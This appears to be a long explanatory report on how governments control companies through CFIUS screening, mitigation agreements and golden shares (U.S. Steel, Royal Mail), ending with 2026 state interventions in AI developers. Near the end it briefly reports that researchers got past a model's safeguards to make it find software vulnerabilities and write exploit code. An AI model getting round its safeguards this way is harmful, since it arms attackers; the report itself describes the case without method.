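Before blocking a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and must conclude that laws other than emergency economic powers do not give adequate protection. The president can then stop a pending deal or order the investor to sell what it has already bought, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the order. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's action or those findings.

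### What conditions can CFIUS impose?

The simplest conditions CFIUS can impose restrict access. A company may have to keep certain technical information from its investor, separate its computer networks, or get approval before foreign nationals visit. Other conditions restrict location, such as requiring the company to keep facilities in the United States or get the government's agreement before moving data abroad.

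CFIUS can also impose conditions on who runs the business, such as requiring a security officer or a director whom the government has approved. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner keeps its economic interest while people acceptable to the government vote its shares. Such an arrangement goes further than Italy's intervention at Pirelli, where Sinochem kept its votes but lost most of its board seats.

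Some agreements affect business decisions. They may guarantee supply to the government for a set period, require the company to consult officials before certain decisions, or reserve rights for the government if the company leaves a line of business. The last two closely resemble reserved powers, though the state holds them by contract and owns no share.

The committee may adopt a condition only if it resolves the security concern, and must consider whether officials can verify and enforce it. At least one agency monitors each agreement, using company reports, inspections and outside auditors. If a company breaks the terms, the committee can impose a fine, agree a plan to correct the breach or ask a court for an injunction. It can also require the company to file any covered transactions it makes over the next five years.

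Agreements bind the parties' successors and last until they expire or the committee ends them. But the committee must periodically review them and end or change any condition that the threat no longer justifies. An agreement is therefore less permanent than a golden share with no expiry date.

CFIUS can reopen a cleared case only if a party gave false or misleading information, left out something material, or materially breached a condition. For a breach, the committee must also decide that no other remedy is adequate. In both the US and the UK, a cleared investor does not face a second review merely because the company's technology has become more dangerous.

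### How often does CFIUS intervene?

CFIUS assessed 140 declarations and 207 notices in 2025, the year covered by the latest annual report. The total of 347 was up from 325 in 2024, and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the whole increase to declarations. The committee cleared 67% of transactions within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days lost to funding lapses.

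Of the 207 notices, 114 went to investigation and 15 ended in clearance with a mitigation agreement or order. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, so there were fewer deals than notices. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. Presidential orders prohibited two more deals. CFIUS also made an agreement in a case that a president had blocked earlier in the year, apparently Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel.

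Most investors who fail to get clearance evidently give up before the president decides. When they do, outsiders may never learn what the government objected to, because presidential orders are public but CFIUS must keep even the existence of a filing confidential.

The committee also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. So most were probably harmless or outside its powers, but officials seem to have a lot to sift through.

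CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 79 visits and five civil penalties for 2024. The committee's account of compliance in 2025 mentions two formal findings that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing, and no fines. The government shutdown that autumn may explain part of the fall in visits. Even so, with 40 visits for 234 sets of conditions, many companies went the whole year without one, and an agreement protecting model weights would need much closer attention.

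### Ralls and the right to answer

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, both executives of the machinery maker Sany. In 2012 it bought four wind farm projects in Oregon without first notifying CFIUS. The projects were in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. The committee ordered Ralls to stop work. That September, President Obama ordered it to sell the projects, and Ralls sued.

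In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The court held that although judges cannot review the president's decision, they can review how the government reached it. Before a company loses its property, the government must give it notice of the intended action, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to respond. The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up these rights by completing the purchase without clearance.

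The court did not question the finding that Chinese-owned wind turbines near a Navy range were dangerous, and it let the government withhold classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015. An investor in an AI developer could use the ruling to see and dispute part of the government's case, which might expose a factual mistake. But the ruling would do little to stop a president who still wanted the investor out after hearing its response.

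### TikTok and the limits of an order to sell

In 2017 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with many American users, and later merged it into TikTok. ByteDance had not filed with CFIUS, which opened a review in 2019. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up, within 90 days, the assets that supported TikTok in the United States.

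ByteDance went to court, arguing among other things that the government was using the purchase of one app to demand the sale of another, larger business that ByteDance had mostly built itself. No court ruled on this argument, because the Biden administration paused the case and negotiated. ByteDance offered to store American data separately and accept outside monitoring, but officials concluded they could not trust the company or check its compliance well enough.

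In April 2024, Congress passed a separate law barring app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance made a qualifying sale. The law applied because TikTok was under Chinese control through ByteDance, so the dispute over Musical.ly did not affect it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. A joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026, and ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake.

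The order had allowed 90 days, but almost five and a half years had passed since it was issued. The delay shows how hard it is to force a sale once the business is large and popular, and its technology belongs to the parent company. An AI developer that had shared its models with a foreign parent for years would raise the same difficulty. The delay doesn't prove that a CFIUS order is legally weak, because much of it came from the government's own choices.

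### Without a foreign person, CFIUS has no jurisdiction

CFIUS could not review an American company's outright purchase of an American AI developer if no foreign person controlled the buyer. The UK, and in some sectors Italy, could review an equivalent purchase by a domestic buyer.

CFIUS also does not supervise what an American-owned developer does between deals. The company can dismiss its safety team, train a more capable model or release the weights publicly without CFIUS review. Some of these decisions might matter far more to national security than a foreign fund's 5% stake, but none is an investment by a foreign person. Other federal laws may apply, and section 721 does not change them.

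Foreign ownership alone does not give CFIUS authority over a developer's decisions. If a foreign company has owned an American developer for years with unconditional clearance, a decision to release a new model is not a covered transaction. To intervene through CFIUS, the government would need a new deal to review or a ground for reopening the old one.

### What does a foreign minority investor change?

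Suppose a foreign state's investment fund wants to buy 9% of Larkmoor, an invented American AI developer whose technology is on the export-control lists. If the fund takes only shares, with no special rights or access to technical information, CFIUS probably has nothing to review. If it also gets a board observer seat, the investment is covered. If it gets a veto over the dismissal of Larkmoor's senior executives, an example in the regulation suggests that it has control.

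Once the deal is covered, CFIUS can impose conditions on Larkmoor as well as the fund. It could make Larkmoor keep the fund's staff away from the model weights, appoint a government-approved security officer, and admit auditors. CFIUS would then have information about Larkmoor's security that it would not have had if all the money had come from Americans.

But the statute allows conditions only to address a risk "that arises as a result of the covered transaction". If officials feared that Larkmoor's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could stop the fund from getting early access to it, but they could not properly use the agreement to delay its public release, because the danger from release would be the same if the fund had never invested.

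CFIUS's authority to impose other conditions is less clear. A duty to keep research in the United States makes sense if the investor could press Larkmoor to move a laboratory abroad, which is plausible for an investor with control but much less so for an observer with a 9% stake. Officials may still obtain conditions that the statute doesn't strictly support, since parties who want to close their deal have little reason to sue over a condition they can accept.

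This leverage is limited because the government would lose its grounds for imposing conditions if the fund dropped its request for an observer seat or Larkmoor raised the money from American investors instead. The government's best remaining chance would be an older foreign investment in Larkmoor that nobody had reported to CFIUS. CFIUS could review that investment however long ago it closed, but any conditions would have to address the risk from that investor.

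## Why do governments sometimes attach a golden share to a screening decision?

Governments attach a golden share to a screening decision when they worry about what the company will decide years after the review has closed. A buyer that needs approval has a reason to agree to the share, which gives the government a veto it can use without waiting for another deal to review. The United States did this in June 2025, when President Trump let the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes the result as the US government's first golden share.

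### From prohibition to approval

Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel in a deal worth $14.9 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, as did President Biden, Vice President Harris and Trump, then a candidate. CFIUS found a threat to national security, but its members could not agree on the remedy and referred the case to Biden, who prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025.

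The committee worried mainly about Nippon Steel's future decisions. Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025) quotes a letter in which CFIUS warned that Nippon Steel, as a global company, might one day cut American production because of its interests elsewhere. Ordinary conditions against this risk are hard to write because nobody in 2025 could list every decision that might reduce steelmaking in 2032. A veto lets officials judge each decision when it comes up.

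In September 2024 Nippon Steel had already proposed that Americans hold most of the seats on U.S. Steel's board, including three independent directors, according to *Golden share in US Steel could scare off foreign investors*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Sun (Malaysia). In April 2025 Trump told CFIUS to review the purchase again from the beginning. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) note in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that no president had previously reopened a case that a predecessor had closed.

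Trump's order of 13 June, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, keeps the purchase prohibited unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". A breach could therefore put Nippon Steel's ownership in question, a much bigger threat than a fine. The sale closed on 18 June.

The companies have not published the agreement, but they have described its main terms. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists about $11 billion of new investment by 2028, an American chief executive and a board with a majority of US citizens. Three independent directors report to the government on whether the company is complying. U.S. Steel also had to issue the government one "Class G" preferred share.

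### What does the share cover?

The share pays no dividends, and the government cannot transfer it. It lets the government appoint and remove one director, and U.S. Steel needs the government's written consent for decisions listed in its charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list from the June 2025 charter.

| Decision that needs consent | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
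| Changing the charter | Changes that the national security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal domicile abroad | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investment | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant | Ends on 18 June 2027; temporary idling and emergencies exempt |
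| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Ends on 18 June 2035; same exemptions |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Ends on 18 June 2030 |
| Making a major purchase of an American competitor | None |
| Selling steel at an average price below 85% of a market index | Measured over six months |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from Japan's state lenders and research aid in Japan exempt |
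| Rejecting officials' recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Making major changes to where the company gets steel and raw materials | Changes intended to benefit the company or its customers exempt |

The list of vetoes extends to prices and pay, well beyond the British golden shares of the 1980s, most of which protected a cap on shareholdings. But some of the vetoes are weaker than they look. A company can usually argue that a new supplier is meant to benefit its business, so the sourcing exception could exempt most of the changes the rule is meant to restrict.

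According to the companies' summary, the government can also block the transfer of production or jobs out of the United States. The charter clause does not list this power separately, although the restrictions on closing plants would prevent many such transfers.

The share has no expiry date, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it "perpetual", but the vetoes that matter most to steelworkers expire. Under the June 2025 charter, U.S. Steel could close Granite City without consent starting two years after the sale. The company has since adopted a new version, which may have changed some of these terms.

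### Who holds the powers?

While Trump is president, the June charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or someone he designates. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. PublicSource pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump, although the White House told reporters that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is".

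In practice the difference may be small, because a later president could tell the two departments what to do. In *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans*, Heifetz likewise treats Trump's personal role as mostly presentation, because CFIUS always answers to the president. The consent clause is more troubling because it contains no criteria for refusing a request and no deadline for answering one. The EU's Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares partly because they had both.

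Trump (2025) stated in a letter to U.S. Steel's general counsel on 20 November 2025 that he held the Class G share. He designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to use its powers and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. Both appointments last as long as the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

The companies had described the government's appointee as an independent director, but Shapiro is a government employee, so he can only be independent of Nippon Steel. His seat should give the government early notice of plans it might want to veto.

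### Did Trump use the share at Granite City?

The first test of the golden share was U.S. Steel's plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to Levy's *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel*, the company had idled one of the plant's two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, so by 2025 the plant was only processing steel slabs from elsewhere. That September, the company told workers that this would stop too.

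*Tools of Statecraft* states that 800 people at U.S. Steel's Granite City plant would soon have been out of work, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had promised to keep paying them, according to AIST's summary in *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U.S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the shutdown. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and promised to supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely".

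People involved have since given different accounts of what happened:

- The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as Transport Topics reported.
- In January 2026 Burritt denied that Trump had vetoed the closure, despite Trump's own claims. He told CBS News, in *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, that the company had recently restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had risen. He accepted that closing a plant in future would need approval.
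- In June 2026 a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had exercised the share. "A little bit," he replied, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. But he also indicated that the government had not needed to use it, because the two sides had mostly agreed. He summed up the approach as "noses in, fingers out".

These accounts are compatible if Lutnick threatened a veto and Burritt gave way before anyone issued one. *Tools of Statecraft* overstates this as an exercise of the veto, but Burritt's denial leaves out why the company suddenly changed its mind. Rising demand may explain why the furnace restarted later, but it's a less convincing explanation for a reversal within weeks of the announcement, just after a cabinet member had objected.

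Burritt had reasons to play down the conflict, since he needs the administration's goodwill and supports its steel tariffs. Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called the share "fantastic" and said it had not changed the company's strategy. The administration had reason to play the conflict up, so that it could take credit for saving the plant. If the veto works mainly as a threat, counting formal refusals will understate its effect.

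### The union talks of 2026

The steelworkers' contract with U.S. Steel expired on 1 September 2026. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) quotes Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, who thought the share would give the union "leverage over terms and conditions that are hard to bargain over". The company had already accepted limits on closing plants, so the union already had a starting point. Lee Howard Adler, a professor at Cornell, expected the same limits to make the company more careful about costs and slow the talks.

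However, the golden share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, which was one of the union's main fears when it opposed the sale.

The union and US Steel later reached a tentative contract covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites. It includes $4.5 billion of investment at plants where the union represents the workers. The union said this gave its members more security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). Members had not yet voted on the contract, and the union had not set a date for the vote.

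The claim is plausible, although a union has an incentive to praise its own deal. The government had bargained for steel production in the United States, while the union wanted work at particular plants, so the share protected workers only where the two aims overlapped.

### What does a share add to a contract?

CFIUS could have put most of these terms in an ordinary agreement, so the use of a share was newer than many of the terms attached to it. David Plotinsky, the former Justice Department official, thought the U.S. Steel share was close to what CFIUS already does, but he also told S&P Global that "it is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews".

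A golden share also changes how the government can enforce its terms. When a company breaks an ordinary agreement, the government has to seek a penalty or a court order afterwards. Cravath argues that a golden share makes the government an active shareholder that can decide matters directly. U.S. Steel's charter limits the company's powers and declares any listed act without consent "null and void". That is a strong remedy against a merger or the sale of a plant, because the other party would not get a secure title. It is weaker against a physical act such as a shutdown, because declaring the shutdown void does not restart the furnace.

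A golden share is also harder to remove than an ordinary condition, which CFIUS has to end once the threat no longer justifies it. Nippon Steel owns all of U.S. Steel's ordinary shares and could normally rewrite the charter, but any change now needs the government's consent. The same kind of entrenchment protected British golden shares. If Nippon Steel sold U.S. Steel to an American company, most of the reasons for the agreement would disappear, but the vetoes in the charter would stay until the government agreed to remove them. The charter does allow for changes under Article XII of the unpublished agreement, which might set out a way to end the arrangement.

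The share's most important benefit is that it lets the government intervene after the screening decision. For example, the government will be able to veto a plan to close a plant in 2034. Without the share, it would have had to rely on conditions it had thought of by June 2025, or wait for another foreign deal.

*Tools of Statecraft* also argues that a veto can benefit the company. Ordinary conditions usually set fixed limits, whereas a veto lets managers persuade officials that a particular closure makes sense. This is a fair point, but it assumes that officials will judge each request on its merits. They could also use a request about one plant to ask for a favour at another.

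Heifetz, who is more sceptical about the motive, thinks the label "golden share" helped the administration present a foreign takeover as a partnership after Trump had promised to block it. Political convenience probably explains the label and the clause about the company's name, but it does not explain the vetoes over closing plants, which directly address the risk that CFIUS had identified.

### Does US law authorise the share?

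Section 721 lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to reduce a risk to national security. The words "any agreement" are broad enough to include an agreement to issue a golden share. But the conditions must address a risk that arises from the foreign purchase.

Heifetz argues that several terms fail this test. In his view, neither protecting salaries nor stopping the company from moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh to another American city has national security value. He also doubts there was much risk to begin with, since Japan is a close ally and the US defence industry does not rely on U.S. Steel.

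*Tools of Statecraft* defends the share in four steps:

1. The president decides what threatens national security, and the statute bars courts from reviewing that finding.
2. Courts can review the terms of an agreement, but they would measure those terms against the threat as the government has defined it.
3. The terms do not seem to violate any constitutional right that the Supreme Court has extended to companies.
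4. Nothing suggests that the government denied the companies the fair procedure that *Ralls* requires, and even if it had, it could hold further proceedings to put this right.

The comment adds that the companies agreed to the terms and could have abandoned the sale instead.

This is a good argument that a lawsuit would fail, but a less persuasive one that the statute authorises every item on the list. If the government alone defines the threat and courts accept its definition, almost any condition will pass, including one that Congress never had in mind. Heifetz makes the same point as a criticism, since no court or other body polices CFIUS in practice. The vetoes on closing plants and moving the company abroad are clearly linked to the risk of losing steel production. A ban on cutting pay has a much weaker link to national security, though officials could argue that lower pay would drive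 away skilled workers.

The question may never reach a court. Nippon Steel got the company it wanted and would risk losing it by breaking the agreement. Rival bidders and unions would struggle to show that the share had harmed them in a way a court could remedy.

Cooley and colleagues point out that nothing in the current rules stops CFIUS from demanding golden shares in other deals, even without the president's involvement. Their warning that CFIUS could "effectively nationalize" any business with a conceivable link to national or economic security overstates what a list of vetoes can do, since the government gets no profits and cannot run the company. But CFIUS could demand a golden share whenever a foreign investor bought into an American AI developer and it found a risk. Friedman and colleagues see a sign of restraint in Trump's own investment policy, which directs CFIUS to stop using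 complex and open-ended agreements.

A later president could also revise the decision. Trump relied on a clause in Biden's order that reserved the right to issue further orders, and his own order contains a similar clause.

### The Royal Mail share

The UK made a similar bargain over Royal Mail, the national postal company. In December 2024 the government approved the takeover of Royal Mail's parent company by EP Group, which belongs to the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský. In return the government got a golden share that requires its consent to major changes in Royal Mail's ownership, headquarters or tax residence.

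The golden share gave the government a new veto, although press reports often described the government as "retaining" a golden share. The state had sold the last of its ordinary shares in 2015. EP agreed to the veto in legally binding undertakings to the government, which are separate from a final order under the National Security and Investment Act. The deal also went through national security screening, so the government had two ways of influencing the buyer at the same time.

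The British list is much shorter than the American one. It would not let ministers stop Royal Mail from closing a sorting office or cutting pay. Ministers need such vetoes less because the regulator Ofcom already enforces the company's duty to deliver letters across the country. The US government has no comparable regulator that can make a steel company keep a plant open, which may be one reason it asked for more vetoes.

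Using undertakings also avoided a legal question raised by the U.S. Steel share. A final order must address a risk to national security, and it would be hard to show that where a postal company pays tax creates one, but a buyer can make promises about tax voluntarily. The government's leverage still depended on EP wanting the deal to go through smoothly.

### How can a state get a golden share in a company it never owned?

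The simplest way for a government to get a golden share is to bargain for one when the company needs approval for a deal, as the US government did with U.S. Steel. This costs the state little money, but the company has to want the deal badly enough, and the government's threat to refuse has to be credible. In the United States, the deal must also involve a foreign investor. British ministers could try this approach with a domestic buyer, because the 2021 Act covers buyers of any nationality.

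A state can also ask for a share in return for money. In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The Commerce Department claimed that its discretion over grants allowed it to demand shares in exchange. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls this a leap from a power to spend to a power to invest, and contrasts it with the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress had explicitly authorised. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could find the transaction "unauthorized, void, or voidable".

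The Defense Department's stakes in its suppliers raise the same problem. In 2025 it announced that it was taking a 15% stake, valued at $400 million, in the rare earths company MP Materials. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) found that the department had never stated a legal basis and that its likely justifications were weak. But the lawyer Peter Harrell thinks the government has "colorable" authority to take far more stakes than it has in the past.

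Intel and MP Materials gave the government ordinary equity, but a lender or grant-maker could ask for vetoes instead, and a company facing bankruptcy could hardly refuse. The more likely obstacle is how long the veto would last. Columbia Law School's *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026) describes how American governments have historically presented such stakes as reluctant and temporary responses to a crisis. A permanent veto in return for a short-term loan would clearly depart from that. An AI developer that can raise money privately would also have little reason to accept one.

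Legislation could give a government a golden share in a company that needs neither its approval nor its money. A parliament could require every company of a certain kind to issue one, much as Italy's 1994 decree required state companies to write special powers into their articles before privatisation. An EU country would also have to meet the Court of Justice's conditions for golden shares. In the United States, a law aimed at one named company would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge, as the TikTok law did, although that law survived.

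If a company refuses to issue a golden share, a state can compel it to do so and pay compensation. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, though courts might disagree about whether a veto amounts to a taking. The sum would be difficult to calculate because a golden share has almost no value of its own but can make everyone else's shares worth less. If a developer is worth $100 billion and investors would pay 2% less for it under a government veto, the owners would lose $2 billion, even if the golden share had a face value of one dollar.

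The power to force a company to issue a golden share also weakens the case for using one, because a legislature with that power can usually write the same vetoes into a statute, along with a duty to give the government information. The British Steel law of 2025 went further and let ministers direct the company without holding shares in it.

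## What have governments used so far to control AI developers?

The strongest publicly known intervention in an American AI developer's release decisions used export controls rather than a golden share or investment screening. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad or show to foreigners. The US Commerce Department used them in June 2026, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded by withdrawing its two newest models worldwide for 18 days.

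Italy and China have used investment screening to keep foreign buyers away from their AI companies. The closest thing to a golden share is also in China, where state bodies hold small stakes in technology companies that come with a board seat.

| Intervention | Power used | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's veto of the sale of Tecnologia Intelligente, 2023 | Screening | Kept an owner out |
| China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus, 2026 | Screening | Removed an owner |
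| China's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, 2021 | Shares with a board seat | Gave the state a way to steer the company |
| US talks on 5% of OpenAI, 2026 | Ordinary shares | Nothing so far |
| US designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, 2026 | Military purchasing | Put pressure on the company |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Export controls | Steered a release |
| Limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | Steered a release |
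| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise | Set expectations without legal force |

### Screening

In March 2023 the Italian government used golden power to stop Nebius, a Dutch technology company, from buying Tecnologia Intelligente, an Italian company that reportedly sells AI products and services. According to media reports cited by Cleary Gottlieb, ministers objected to alleged ties between Nebius and the Russian internet company Yandex. The veto gave the government no say in what Tecnologia Intelligente did with its technology afterwards.

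China had a harder case with Manus, because the company had already left the country and its sale had gone through. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut its staff in China and turned to customers abroad. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

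On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to undo it. The commission issued a one-line statement, according to Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, so outsiders have to infer its reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that officials feared losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and that they saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese rules.

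The legal basis was China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. They require a filing when a foreign investor gains control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Control includes the ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. If officials prohibit a completed deal, they can order the parties to sell the shares or assets and return the business to its state before the deal.

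The penalties for disobeying include sanctions on a company's credit record, which seem mild compared with the UK's fines of up to 5% of turnover. The authorities had more leverage over the people who ran Manus. They had barred two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

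Meta maintained that its purchase of Manus was lawful, but it gave the company up. In June, Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relayed a report that early Chinese investors would buy it back for the same $2 billion. Manus announced the separation on 11 August and warned that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was independent again under its founders by early September.

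Meta had owned Manus for about seven and a half months when the split was announced, whereas Nexperia owned all of Newport Wafer Fab for 32 months. Even in that shorter time, Meta may have learned how Manus built its agent.

Zhou concludes that moving a company's headquarters abroad will not protect a sale if its technology and people remain closely connected to China. That is probably true when the Chinese authorities can reach the founders. The UK's 2021 Act also covers some foreign companies, but British ministers would have much less leverage over founders living in California.

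### Government shareholdings

#### China's 1% stakes

In April 2021 a company owned by three Chinese state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. Reuters reported in August 2021 that the stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times later reported that this director had a say in strategy, investments and senior appointments, and influence over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. State-linked investors have taken similar stakes in other Chinese technology companies.

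A holder of 1% would not normally get a board seat, so the state's influence comes from the rights attached to the stake, as with a golden share. One director out of three can't outvote the others, but managers have good reason to listen to a director who represents the government that licenses their business.

The stake lets the state steer the ByteDance subsidiary without waiting for a sale. But its main purpose seems to be control over online content, so it is weak evidence of how such a share would work at a company deciding whether to release a frontier AI model. The state's formal rights also do not cover the whole group, because it bought into a subsidiary rather than the parent company.

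#### The proposed American stakes

The US government has discussed taking shares in AI developers, but for a different purpose. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* reported in June 2026 that the talks with OpenAI began in 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, first proposed the idea. The 5% stake reported in July would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026).

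Altman also wanted other leading AI companies to contribute a 5% stake each, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). The shares could go into a public fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays the returns to residents. NDTV's *OpenAI May Offer 5% Stake To US Government Under New Proposal* adds that the plan would probably need congressional approval.

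The proposed 5% government stake in OpenAI was meant to share the profits of AI and ease political pressure on the company before it sold shares to the public. It was unclear whether the government's shares would carry votes, but even with votes, an ordinary 5% stake brings no veto. To block the release of a model, the government would need a separate right in OpenAI's charter, like the one it has over plant closures at U.S. Steel.

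A large financial stake might make the government more reluctant to intervene. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose more than $4 billion on a stake of the size discussed.

No agreement on a government stake was publicly known by late October 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that the two had not discussed one. Anthropic had instead proposed taxing AI companies and distributing the money to the public.

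Despite the lack of a deal, the Trump administration has been willing to own shares in other companies. By late October it had announced 43 deals for stock, or for warrants it might later exchange for stock, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. They included investments in chipmaking, mining and quantum computing.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

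Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

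Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the order was binding but called it a misunderstanding. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

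#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

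Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It binds the company that receives it, and the government does not have to publish it. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

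Commerce could also act without other departments' agreement. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Applications for export licences normally go to the departments of State, Defense and Energy as well.

#### Why did Commerce act?

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

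Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment, which was not published, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the danger justified a worldwide shutdown.

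#### How did Anthropic get its models back?

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he could change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

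In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to some new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that it also blocks more harmless requests from people writing and debugging code.

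Commerce steered Anthropic's decisions about a product already on sale. Formally, it only prohibited access without a licence, but Anthropic had to offer something to get the prohibition lifted. CFIUS obtains conditions from investors in much the same way, but Commerce could act without a transaction.

Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

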